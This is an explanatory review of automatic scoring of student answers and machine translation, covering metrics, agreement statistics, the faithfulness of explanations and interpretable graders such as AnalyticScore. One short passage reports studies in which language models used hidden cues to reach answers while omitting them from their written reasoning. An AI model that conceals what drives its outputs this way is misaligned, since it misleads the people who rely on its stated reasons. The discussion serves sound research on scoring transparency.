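# Transparency and accuracy in automatic scoring: which scores can be traced to their inputs, and what that costs

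## How automatic scores are made and checked

Automatic scoring means using software to rate the quality of a text with a number. Testing companies use it to grade essays and short answers, translation researchers use it to compare systems, and developers of language models use it to rate what their models write. A program that does this is called a *scorer*, though translation researchers usually call theirs a *metric*.

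One American school test gives students an article about the trade in exotic pets and asks them to explain how pandas and koalas are alike and how both differ from pythons. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (Kim, Hardy and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one student's reply: pandas and koalas are both specialists, since pandas eat almost nothing but bamboo and koalas almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves, while "Pythons are the generalists." Suppose a scorer gives this answer 2 points. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from translation. A machine translated the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") as "I don't speak Spanish!", and the translation received 25 out of 100.

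The student may have earned the 2 by naming the two diets, by using the word "generalists", or by writing more than other students. The 25 may reflect two wrong words, or something about the sentence that no reader would think of. How much anyone can find out about the source of either score depends on how the scorer works.

### The families of scorer

The simplest metrics count matches. BLEU computes the share of word sequences in the machine's output that also occur in a *reference*, usually a human translation, and penalizes output that is too short. Against the reference "We don't speak Italian", the output above matches on two of its four words and one of its three two-word sequences. chrF does the same with sequences of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still gets partial credit. A reader can check either count by hand, but neither shows that "Spanish" makes the sentence false.

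BERTScore and YiSi-1 replace exact matches with degrees of similarity. A neural network turns each word into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that depends on the word's context, and words with related uses tend to get similar lists. BERTScore matches words in the translation to words in the reference by the similarity of their embeddings, then computes how well each text covers the other. YiSi-1 works in much the same way but gives rarer words more weight. With either metric, "Spanish" would probably get partial credit, perhaps undeserved, where the reference has "Italian".

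Madnani and Cahill (2018), in *Automated Scoring*, cite work on essay scoring going back to 1966 and say that such systems usually rely on a response's grammar and spelling errors, organisation, and relevance to the question. Developers wrote code to measure each of these features, then used regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduced the grades people gave. Length can predict essay grades very well, but Madnani and Cahill argue that it should not be a feature because it is not part of writing ability.

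Neural networks trained on human ratings don't use named features. Developers fine-tune them, which means taking a network already trained on a large body of text and training it further until its output approximates human scores. COMET-22 computes its score from embeddings of the source sentence, the translation and the reference. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model with 12 billion adjustable weights, and is fine-tuned on translation ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller network, on student answers and their grades. All three are *learned metrics*, meaning scorers that developers fitted to data, and so is regression on essay features. The networks are also *black-box scorers*, because nobody can follow a sentence through as many as 12 billion weights, whereas a person can read a regression's short list.

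An *LLM judge* is a large language model that is given a text and instructions and returns a score. For the 2025 WMT campaign, Lavie and colleagues gave twelve general-purpose models the same standard prompt, without fine-tuning or worked examples. The prompt in *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) asks for a quality score but does not require the model to name errors or justify the score. The prompt in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) asks for a score from 0 to 100 and a list of problems, each with its type and severity. The list gives the reader more to examine, but it may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how the model reached its score.

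*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2024) adds a distinction between reference-based and reference-free metrics, which applies across these families. Reference-based metrics need a reference translation, while reference-free metrics compare the output directly with the source, so they can be used on new text that nobody has translated yet. The paper also describes a smaller group of metrics whose score is the probability a text-generating model assigns to the translation.

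### Agreement on grades

Researchers generally define a scorer's accuracy as its agreement with human scores, as Madnani and Cahill note. For school grades, simple percentage agreement is a poor measure. It treats a near miss and a gross error alike, and it flatters a scorer that hands out the most common grade to everybody. The usual measure is *quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK), which deals with both problems:

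$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here O<sub>ij</sub> is the number of answers to which the human gave grade i and the scorer gave grade j. E<sub>ij</sub> is the number expected by chance if both kept their overall mix of grades but assigned them independently. It equals the number of answers the human graded i times the number the scorer graded j, divided by the total number of answers. The factor (i − j)² makes an error of two grades count four times as much as an error of one.

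Take ten answers with grades from 0 to 2.

| | Scorer gives 0 | Scorer gives 1 | Scorer gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human gives 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Human gives 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Human gives 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

The two agree on seven answers and differ by one grade on three, so the top of the fraction is 3. By chance, we would expect 4.6 differences of one grade and 2.1 of two grades, so the bottom is 4.6 + 4 × 2.1 = 13. QWK is 1 − 3/13, or about 0.77.

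If the scorer had given a 2 to the answer that it graded 1 and the human graded 0, exact agreement would still be seven out of ten, but the top of the fraction would rise to 6 and the bottom to 14, so QWK would fall to 0.57. A scorer that gave all ten answers the middle grade would match the human on four and have a QWK of zero. Perfect agreement gives a QWK of 1, and agreement worse than chance gives a negative value.

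### Agreement on rankings

Translation ratings usually use a finer scale, and researchers mostly care which of two translations is better. Two older statistics are still common. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. *Kendall correlation* is the share of all item pairs that the two sets order alike, minus the share they order differently.

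Kendall and Pearson correlations can disagree sharply. Suppose people score three translations 90, 88 and 20. One automatic scorer gives 88, 90 and 20, swapping two translations that are almost equally good. Another gives 90, 20 and 88, swapping a good translation with a terrible one. Each puts one pair out of three in the wrong order, so Kendall is 0.33 for both. Pearson is above 0.99 for the first and −0.46 for the second. Because Pearson is sensitive to the size of differences, a single extreme score can dominate it.

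WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, has used more specialised measures at two levels. *System-level* measures assess whether a scorer ranks whole translation systems correctly when its scores are averaged over many passages. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of system pairs that the scorer and the human raters put in the same order. *Soft pairwise accuracy* also takes account of how clear the difference is. For each pair of systems A and B, the organisers run one significance test on the human scores and another on the scorer's. Each test gives a p-value, which here is near 0 when the evidence strongly favours A, near 1 when it strongly favours B, and about 0.5 when it favours neither. The scorer's result for each pair is 1 minus the gap between the two p-values, and its overall result is the average over all pairs.

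If the human p-value is 0.05 and the scorer's is 0.45, the scorer gets 0.60 for that pair. Plain pairwise accuracy would give it 1, because both p-values favour A. If the scorer's p-value were 0.55 instead, plain accuracy would fall to 0, but the soft version would fall only to 0.50. On the 2025 data the two measures gave similar values, but Lavie and colleagues found that the soft version separated the scorers into 20 statistically distinct groups and the plain one into 10.

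At *segment level*, the scorer judges single passages, and ties become a problem. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) treats ties as a minor matter for whole systems, whose averages are rarely equal. But people often give two single translations the same score, whereas a neural metric that outputs long decimals almost never does. *Tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy* gives credit for ties that the scorer gets right, and for each scorer it sets a threshold below which a difference counts as a tie. Suppose people score three translations 100, 100 and 60, and the metric gives 0.91, 0.90 and 0.70. The metric gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold, and all three with a threshold of 0.02.

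Tie-calibrated accuracy compares only translations of the same passage, because otherwise a scorer could do well by guessing which passages are hard to translate. To expose measures with this weakness, WMT includes a scorer that sees only the source text and so gives every translation of a passage the same score. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that this scorer still had a Pearson correlation of 0.26 over all the 2024 English–German scores. Its tie-calibrated accuracy was 0.43, which is what any scorer gets on those data by calling every pair a tie. An accuracy of 0.5 on those data is therefore only 0.07 better than a scorer that cannot tell the translations apart.

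DiIanni and Deutsch object that tie-calibrated accuracy, like Kendall, ignores the size of a difference. They built artificial scorers that each counted a single category of human-marked error perfectly. Under tie-calibrated accuracy, a scorer's rank depended more on how frequent the errors it counted were than on how severe they were. Their alternative, *Pairwise Difference Pearson*, takes the score differences between translations of the same passage, pools them over the whole test set and computes a Pearson correlation. Under this measure, severity mattered more than frequency, but a single extreme outlier can distort the result. According to *Hy-MT3*, WMT's official segment-level measure for 2026 was a version of Pairwise Difference Pearson. Segment-level figures from 2025 and 2026 are therefore on different scales, and a change between them is not evidence of progress or decline.

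### The two main test beds

The standard data set for student answers is ASAP-SAS, which first appeared as a public contest on the data-science site Kaggle. It holds answers by US schoolchildren to ten questions: five in science, three on informational texts (including the panda question) and two on literature. Answers run from one to five sentences, and two people graded each one on a three- or four-point rubric. Kim and colleagues used about 17,000 answers for training and tuning and about 5,200 for testing, with 295 to 599 test answers per question. They call it the largest public collection of its kind in English but warn that it covers a tiny fraction of the questions, subjects and students in real tests.

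The WMT evaluation task, which changes every year, compares automatic scores with human ratings. Its organisers ask participants to score the output of many translation systems, using the source passages and, for most language pairs, a reference. The 2025 edition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each, and evaluated 48 scorers. The organisers chose difficult, paragraph-length passages. For 14 of the pairs, annotators marked the errors in a translation and then set a slider between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect"). For the other two, they used MQM, which computes the score from the marked errors.

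For its October 2026 edition, WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs, eight of them as priorities, and replaced references written from scratch with edited or machine-generated ones. The human ratings also changed. Annotators see three translations of a passage at once, according to the instructions for score prediction (WMT, 2026). These changes alone may make a metric that depends heavily on the reference perform differently from one year to the next.

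### Why human agreement is the yardstick, and how far to trust it

The only standard for a grade or a translation score is the judgment of competent people, so the natural test of an automatic scorer is whether it agrees with a person about as well as a second person does. On ASAP-SAS, according to figures that Kim and colleagues take from earlier work, agreement between the two human graders, measured by QWK, averages 0.88. It ranges from 0.75 on one of the informational reading questions to 0.96 on one of the literature questions. A scorer with a QWK of 0.75 would therefore match the agreement between human graders on the first question but fall far short of it on the second.

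Translation raters differ much more. For *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a single translation was typically almost 16 points.

An automatic scorer can agree with human raters better than they agree with each other, because disagreement between two raters reflects the errors of both. Suppose each rater's score is the true quality plus independent random error, and the two raters' scores correlate at 0.64. A scorer that reported the true quality exactly would then correlate with either rater at the square root of 0.64, which is 0.80. A scorer trained on many people's ratings can come closer to their shared view than any one of them does, so it needs no superhuman insight to agree with one rater better than a second rater does.

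In *Hy-MT3*, experts revised the scores of ten annotators and averaged them into a single standard. Individual annotators agreed with this standard about which of two translations was better 54.7% of the time on average, and the team's LLM judge did better than seven of the ten. If anything, the comparison favoured the annotators, because the standard came from their own scores.

Whether automatic metrics appear to have overtaken human raters can also depend on which measure is applied to the same data. DiIanni and Deutsch ranked two extra rounds of human ratings from 2023 alongside automatic metrics. For English to German, the human ratings came first and second under Pairwise Difference Pearson, but fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy.

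A scorer that matches people on average can still miss failures that people catch. In 2025 some systems translated English into Serbian in the wrong alphabet, and human raters scored many of the results close to zero. Lavie and colleagues tested how well a second annotator and each automatic scorer could pick out the worst translations. The annotator reached 86% and the best automatic scorer 74% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed failures and false alarms.

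## What makes a score traceable

Researchers use "traceable" to mean different things. *One-Eval* (2026), which describes a system for testing language models, uses it for evaluations that record every setting and every scored item so that others can repeat the run. *3DCity-LLM* (2026) uses it for ratings from LLM judges that also write out their reasons. A testing company could meet both standards for the 2 on the panda question, and the student still might not know what earned it. The record would show only that the scorer returned a 2, and the written reasons might be unrelated to how the scorer produced that score.

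Under a stricter definition, a score is traceable if defined steps produce it from stated inputs and a person can inspect each step. Leiter and colleagues, who write about translation metrics, and Kim and colleagues, who write about school tests, define the related terms in detail but disagree about when an explanation has to match the computation.

### Interpretable and explainable scorers

Leiter and colleagues call a metric *interpretable* if people can understand it without further help, as they can with a decision tree. They call it *explainable* if the metric itself or an added tool can provide explanations that make its decisions or output clearer to some audience. Most modern translation metrics are not interpretable, but they can still be explainable.

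Leiter and colleagues deliberately define "explainable" broadly. Their definition covers *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate tool produces for a scorer that gives none of its own, and explanations that describe a translation's faults without showing how the metric works. They included the latter partly because several research competitions had already judged explanations only by how well they accounted for the output.

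An explanation can cover one decision, such as why a metric gave a particular sentence 0.5, or the whole model. To study the whole model, researchers can, for example, change a name or a number in many translations and see whether the score falls. Leiter and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which standard metrics often missed wrong names and numbers. Such studies can reveal a metric's weaknesses, but they don't show why a particular sentence got its score.

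The main example separates two qualities that people often confuse. A machine translates "Things became complicated" into German as "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert". The verb should be "wurden", because "bekamen" means "received". A metric gives the translation 0.8 out of 1. One explanation for the score is that the verb is wrong but a reader can easily infer the meaning. The other is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters.

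Translation experts would find the first explanation more *plausible*, meaning more convincing. But if the metric works by counting letters, only the second is *faithful*. Readers can't tell which is faithful from the explanations alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should never ask people to rate an explanation's faithfulness. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already understand the model, and so can only judge whether the explanation is plausible. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation.

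### Which purposes need faithfulness

Leiter and colleagues list four goals for explanations, only two of which require faithfulness. Developers diagnosing and improving a metric need to find its real faults, and a merely plausible explanation can lead them to believe that a broken metric works. People checking a metric for social bias, such as giving men's names more importance than women's, need faithfulness for the same reason.

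The other two goals are to make scores more informative for users and to help annotators mark errors faster. Users misread scores that come without explanation. For example, one research team distrusted BERTScore because it gave 0.74 to a nonsensical text, but BERTScore's values usually fall in a narrow range, so 0.74 may not be high. For these two goals, Leiter and colleagues consider faithfulness desirable but unnecessary. If the score is right and an expert finds the explanation convincing, the explanation very likely describes the translation's real faults, even if the metric computed the score differently. A translator who learns from it that "bekamen" is the wrong verb can still correct the error.

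This argument works only if the person reading the explanation can tell whether it is good. A beginner in German can't judge that, so they have to trust earlier tests of how often experts accepted the metric's explanations.

Kim and colleagues take the stricter view that every use of explanations in testing, including feedback to learners, depends on faithfulness. This seems too strong for practice exercises. A student can use a correct comment that their answer never mentions pythons, even if the score was based on something else. But a student who disputes an exam grade needs to know what the grade was based on.

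### Four requirements for test scores

Kim and colleagues derive four principles from the needs of test takers, test developers, and test users such as teachers, administrators and policymakers. They took these needs from the literature on educational testing and have not yet checked them with real people.

- **Faithful.** An explanation must accurately reflect the computation behind the score. All three groups depend on this. A developer who wants to know why a scorer favours some students, for example, will fix the wrong part if the explanation is false.
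- **Grounded.** Each initial feature must stand for something that people can understand and identify in the student's work and the question. Developers need this to see whether the scorer picks up evidence of the right knowledge, and test users need it to judge whether the features cover the rubric. "The answer states that pandas eat bamboo" is a grounded feature. The similarity between two embeddings is much less so, because nobody can put into words what a particular value means.
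- **Traceable.** The scorer must consist of steps that each do a specific, well-defined piece of reasoning on clearly specified inputs, and together the steps must account for the whole score. Test takers need this to satisfy themselves that a grade is fair, especially when a lot depends on it.
- **Interchangeable.** A person must be able to carry out any step in the scorer's place and substitute their own result. If the scorer missed a remark about koalas, an examiner can correct that one entry and work out the new grade. This helps test takers who challenge a grade and developers who look for errors.

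Most of the usual aids to transparency fail these standards. An *attribution* is a number that estimates how much a word moved the score, and software often displays attributions as shading over the text. Dark shading on "bamboo" does not show whether the scorer credited the panda's diet or just a word that good students tend to use, and it gives an examiner no step to correct. A confidence value shows even less, since it only estimates how likely the score is to be right. Kim and colleagues judge that neither aid is grounded, traceable or interchangeable.

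They reject prompted rationales as unfaithful. The reasoning an LLM writes out is not a record of its internal computation, and superficial changes to a prompt can change the model's verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach an answer but did not mention them in their written reasoning.

### Testing each kind of scorer

A scorer can pass some of these tests easily and fail others, as chrF shows. According to the recipe in *Out of the BLEU* (2022), chrF ignores spaces and compares sequences of one to six characters. For each length it takes the share of the output's sequences that match the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's sequences that match the output (recall). It averages each over the six lengths to get P and R, then combines them with extra weight on recall:

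$$\text{chrF} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

For example, the machine's output "I don't speak Spanish!" and the reference "We don't speak Italian" each have 19 characters without spaces, so precision and recall are equal. The two share 14 of 19 single characters, 10 of 18 pairs, 8 of 17 triples, 7 of 16 four-character sequences, 6 of 15 five-character sequences and 5 of 14 six-character sequences. The score is the average of these six fractions, 0.49.

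Anyone with some patience can repeat this calculation. But one of the 14 matching characters is the capital "I" of the wrong pronoun, which counts only because "Italian" starts with the same letter. "We speak Italian", which means the opposite of the source, gets 0.64. The score can be traced fully to its inputs, but those inputs are matching characters rather than merits of the translation.

The table applies the four principles to six scorers. Kim and colleagues reject the LLM judge's rationale and approve their own scorer, AnalyticScore (last row). The other entries follow from their definitions.

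| Scorer | Faithful | Grounded | Traceable | Interchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | Yes, the counts are the computation | Weakly, since character matches are not merits | Yes | Yes |
| Regression on essay features | Yes, the features and weights are the computation | Depends on the features | Yes | Yes, where people can measure the features |
| COMET | Only if an added explanation proves accurate | No, it works on embeddings | No | No |
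| LLM judge with a rationale | Not guaranteed | The rationale can be, but the number may not rest on it | No | No |
| Score summed from marked errors | Yes, from the errors to the score | Yes | Yes, from the errors to the score | Yes, a person can add or remove an error |
| Grade computed from labelled propositions | Yes, from the labels to the grade | Yes | Yes, from the labels to the grade | Yes, a person can change a label |

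Regression on essay features does well in the table only because both the features and the formula are simple. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) notes that developers have used such features in models ranging from logistic regression to deep neural networks. With a deep network, the features are still readable, but nobody can follow the steps from them to the score.

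The tests also don't show that a feature should count toward the score. Essay length is easy to count and trace, but Madnani and Cahill would leave it out. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports the related problem that some of the same features predicted the grades for both syntax and vocabulary. A score labelled "syntax" may therefore partly reflect vocabulary.

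An LLM judge and an error-based metric can produce the same list of errors, but only the metric's score can be calculated from that list. Suppose each lists "Spanish" as the wrong language and "I" as the wrong person. The metric deducts a fixed amount for each error according to its severity, so a reader who thinks one of them is not an error can remove it and calculate the new score. If the LLM judge gives the list along with a score of 25, no rule connects the two, and the reader cannot tell what the score would have been without that error.

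*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) proposes an intermediate approach. A statistical model uses an LLM judge's overall verdicts and written justifications to infer a score for each named quality, such as the rigour or novelty of a scientific paper. These scores add up to the overall score. The sum is easy to check, but the quality scores come from the judge's justifications. If those justifications don't reflect how the judge reached its verdict, the quality scores may not either.

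### How strict the definition should be

A strict standard for traceability can exclude accurate scorers. In 2023 the US National Center for Education Statistics held a competition for scoring open-ended maths answers. Kim and colleagues report that several entries came close to human accuracy but none met the criteria for interpretability.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a neural network can be completely faithful. An explanation approximates what the network did, so the two will differ for some inputs, and a critic can discredit any explanation method by finding one such input. Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers could call a method faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. Leiter and colleagues also accept that complete faithfulness may never be possible.

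This argument applies only where the explanation is simpler than the computation. With chrF, the counts are the computation, so listing them leaves nothing out, and the same is true of adding up errors. But Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim to be "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether that explanation is faithful.

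Measures of faithfulness can also conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a scorer gives 25 to any translation with at least one wrong word. It gives 25 to "I don't speak Spanish!", where "I" and "Spanish" are both wrong, and the explanation highlights only "Spanish". One measure tests whether the highlighted word is enough to produce the score by deleting every other word. The score stays at 25, so the explanation passes. Another measure tests whether the score depends on the highlighted word by deleting that word. The explanation fails this test, because "I" is still wrong and the score stays at 25.

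Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right measure depends on what people use the explanation for. Their example is US credit law, under which a lender who refuses a loan must give the main reasons. Official guidance requires those reasons to describe the "factors actually considered or scored". The law is meant partly to discourage discrimination, and it would fail at that if lenders could give a harmless reason in place of the real one. By the same reasoning, an explanation that settles an exam appeal should meet a stricter standard than a hint about how to revise an answer.

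Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-FACETS* that transparency is a relation between information and an audience, not a fixed property of a system, since figures that an engineer reads easily may mean nothing to a compliance officer. This is a fair point about presentation, and a table of regression weights would not help most schoolchildren. But it can't be the whole definition, because a convincing but false rationale would also seem clear to its audience.

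A different objection is that AnalyticScore still contains a black box, because an LLM decides whether an answer contains each proposition. Kim and colleagues' definition allows this. It requires features whose meaning people can understand, however they are produced, but doesn't require every intermediate value to be readable. This is reasonable because a teacher can check the label "states that pandas eat bamboo" by reading the answer, without knowing how the LLM arrived at it, whereas nobody can check an embedding that way.

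The label may still carry more information than its name suggests. Researchers have studied this in *concept bottleneck models*, where one part predicts named concepts from the input and another computes the output from those concepts (*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, 2025). In one example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps it predict "male" (*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, 2025). Such *leakage* does not reduce accuracy, so it is hard to detect.

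AnalyticScore is probably less prone to leakage, because the LLM assigns its labels without using human grades and can choose from only three values. But the LLM might label well-written answers more favorably, in which case the grade would partly reflect style while appearing to reflect content.

The risk is probably greater for broad qualities such as grammar. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) reports that the Duolingo English Test lets each LLM-based rating affect the total only through one named component of writing ability. This shows where a rating enters the score, but not whether it measures the quality it is named for. In 25 small models without fine-tuning, the paper found that the internal patterns for different rubric criteria had almost interchangeable effects on the score. Those models agreed only modestly with human graders, so the result may not hold for the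 fine-tuned models that testing companies use.

Correcting labels by hand also works only if people agree on them. Kim and colleagues asked seven people to label 50 pairs of answers and propositions in each of three subject areas. Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) was between 0.67 and 0.72, which Kim and colleagues consider acceptable. The LLMs matched the majority label well when an answer lacked the proposition altogether, but often poorly when it contained part of it. Kim and colleagues think this is partly because the category for partial matches is vague, so two examiners who correct the same partial match may well arrive at different grades.

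## The case for computing scores from readable parts

Kim and colleagues built AnalyticScore to meet their own four requirements, but the argument behind it comes from work on decisions in courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when a decision can seriously harm someone, developers should use a model that people can read instead of adding an explanation to a black box.

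Rudin argues that an explanation added to a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the explanation imitated the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. So it must sometimes be wrong, and readers can't tell whether it is wrong about their own case. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misdescribes one decision in ten.

Even an explanation that predicts a program's output well may give the wrong reasons for it. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin thinks it is quite possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. The same mistake is easy to make with exam scoring, because good answers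 tend to be long, so a model that counts words could closely match the scores of a program that doesn't count them.

COMPAS also needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in by hand. If they get 1% wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. Rudin compares this with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm found in data from one Florida county. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates on those data are similar to COMPAS's, and a defendant can check its prediction in seconds.

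Rudin suggests two laws. One would ban black boxes from high-stakes use wherever a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker law would only require an organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker law would suit testing companies, which could keep a neural scorer but would have to publish how much accuracy students gain in exchange for the lost transparency.

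Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, but the claim is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful facts, such as ages and arrests. Somebody has to turn a student's written answer into facts before a simple model can use it. Rudin accepts that this kind of preparation takes expertise and effort, and AnalyticScore uses an LLM for most of it.

### How AnalyticScore grades an answer

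AnalyticScore works in three phases, and only the last one uses human grades. In the first phase, GPT-4.1 reads the question and a large sample of student answers, then lists 15 short statements that many students make and that distinguish their answers from others. Each must be a single claim, so "A because B" becomes two statements. Kim and colleagues set the limit at 15 to keep the list manageable for people, though one literature question with a two-part grading scheme gets 30. The statements come from students' answers, so some may be false. Test developers can review and edit the list.

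In the second phase, another LLM compares each answer with each statement. It labels the pair 2 if the answer directly paraphrases the whole statement, 1 if it paraphrases only the main parts, and 0 otherwise, even if the answer seems to imply the statement. The LLM also writes a short reason for each label, but the system discards the reason. Because an LLM can respond differently each time, the system repeats the question until one label has three votes, which takes three to seven attempts.

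The third phase is ordinal logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting ordered categories. It learns a weight for every label of every statement and adds up the weights that apply:

$$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_{i,\,f(r,c_i)}$$

Here c<sub>i</sub> is one of the k statements, f(r, c<sub>i</sub>) is the label that answer r received for it, and w is the learned weight for that label. The grade depends on which of the learned thresholds the total η reaches. Each label has its own weight, so a partial match need not count as half a full one. The result resembles the points systems doctors use to estimate a patient's risk, which Rudin recommends as a model for machine learning.

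The table applies this to the student's answer about pandas, koalas and pythons. The statements, weights and thresholds are invented, and a real list would be longer. Suppose an answer needs a total of 0 for one point and 2.8 for two.

| Statement | Weight for 0 | Weight for 1 | Weight for 2 | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas eat almost only bamboo | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
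| Koalas eat almost only eucalyptus | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Pandas and koalas have very limited diets | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pythons are generalists | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Pythons can live in many habitats | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |
| **Total** | | | | | **2.4** |

The answer gets one point. The student might object to the third label, arguing that eating "almost nothing but bamboo" is a very limited diet. If an examiner agrees and changes the label from 1 to 2, its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1.0, the total becomes 3.2 and the grade rises to two points. AnalyticScore can also calculate this in advance and show the student what the grade would have been with a different label.

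Voting makes a borderline label only slightly more stable. Suppose the LLM gives the third statement a 2 in 60% of votes and a 1 in the rest. The first label to reach three votes will be 2 in about 68% of runs, so this student would get one point instead of two in almost a third of runs.

Adding up weights also limits which scoring rules are possible. The question asks both how pandas and koalas are alike and how they differ from pythons. If the list of statements were longer, an answer with enough facts about pandas could make up for never mentioning pythons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their regression may miss this kind of logic and suggest trying more complex methods that people can still follow.

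### How reliable the labels are

The seven annotators in the labelling study were five volunteers and two of the paper's authors, all with doctoral-level training and teaching experience. They agreed with each other slightly more on science than on literature. Kim and colleagues then compared the labels from three LLMs with the annotators' majority label. The table gives the QWK over all labels and, in brackets, the F1 score for partial matches alone.

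| Labeller | Science | Informational texts | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 (0.20) | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.53 (0.68) |
| o4-mini | 0.94 (0.50) | 0.81 (0.69) | 0.50 (0.11) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for labelling | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.72 (0.25) | 0.81 (0.18) |

The paper's introduction gives only the bottom row of QWK values, and the other two models did much worse on literature. The fine-tuned Llama model agreed with people far better than o4-mini did on literature, even though it was trained on o4-mini's labels. That gap could be chance, since there are 50 pairs per subject area. The paper's confidence intervals are only about 0.01 or 0.02 wide, which seems much too narrow for so small a sample.

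The QWK values also overstate how well the partial label works. Most answers lack most statements, and all three models detect that reliably. QWK gives little weight to confusing neighbouring labels, such as 1 and 2, but in the example above the student lost a point because of that confusion. Newer models may follow the instructions better, but the category will still be vague.

This weakens the claim of traceability, because there may be no settled answer to whether a label is right. A student can still follow every step from the labels to the grade and find the label that lost them a point, but disputing the grade then means disputing the word "partial". That is better than disputing an unexplained score of 1, because two people can look at the same sentence and argue about it.

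The regression learns its weights from the LLM's labels, which creates a less obvious problem. In science, GPT-4.1-mini called 12.6% of matches partial and 7.6% full, while people called about 3.7% partial and 15.3% full. The model seems to label many matches "partial" that people consider full, so the weight for a partial match probably reflects many full ones. An examiner who corrects such a label to 2 may give the student too much credit. Kim and colleagues did not test whether grades become more accurate when people correct the labels.

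### Concept bottlenecks and additive models

AnalyticScore is closely related to concept bottleneck models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species, and found that correcting the model's mistaken concepts by hand substantially improved its final predictions. A typical bottleneck model uses a neural network trained on labelled examples to predict the concepts, while AnalyticScore prompts an LLM about each statement.

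*EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to essays. Its network rates eight qualities, including thesis clarity, use of evidence and grammar, and computes the grade from those ratings alone, so a teacher can change a rating and see the new grade at once. In tests with four underlying networks, accuracy was always within about 1.3 percentage points of the same network without the bottleneck, and in three cases it was slightly higher. But the ratings used for training came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they reflect Gemini's interpretation of qualities such as thesis clarity. Chaudhary and colleagues leave the comparison with teachers' ratings to future work.

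*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, addresses some of these weaknesses. Three experts defined its concepts and reviewed labels that two LLMs had proposed. The system first learns to predict the concepts, then freezes that part before it learns to grade, so the grades can't distort the concepts during training. It slightly outperformed a black-box grader built on the same network, RoBERTa. F1 averaged over the grades was 0.570 against 0.563 on short answers, 0.545 against 0.526 on essays, and 0.530 against 0.514 on reading-comprehension answers.

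Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when someone overrides the concept ratings. Wrong or random values reduced accuracy by at most 30 to 45 percentage points, so the grade does depend on the ratings. Correct values improved accuracy only slightly or not at all. However, the test replaced the ratings the system was most confident about, which were probably right already, so it doesn't show how much a teacher would gain by correcting the doubtful ones.

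Corrections are also harder to follow because the system adjusts each rating in light of the others before computing the grade, on the assumption that any single rating contains some error. If a teacher raises the rating for evidence, the adjusted ratings for other qualities may change too. The arithmetic is open to inspection, but the system computes the grade from the adjusted ratings rather than directly from those the teacher entered.

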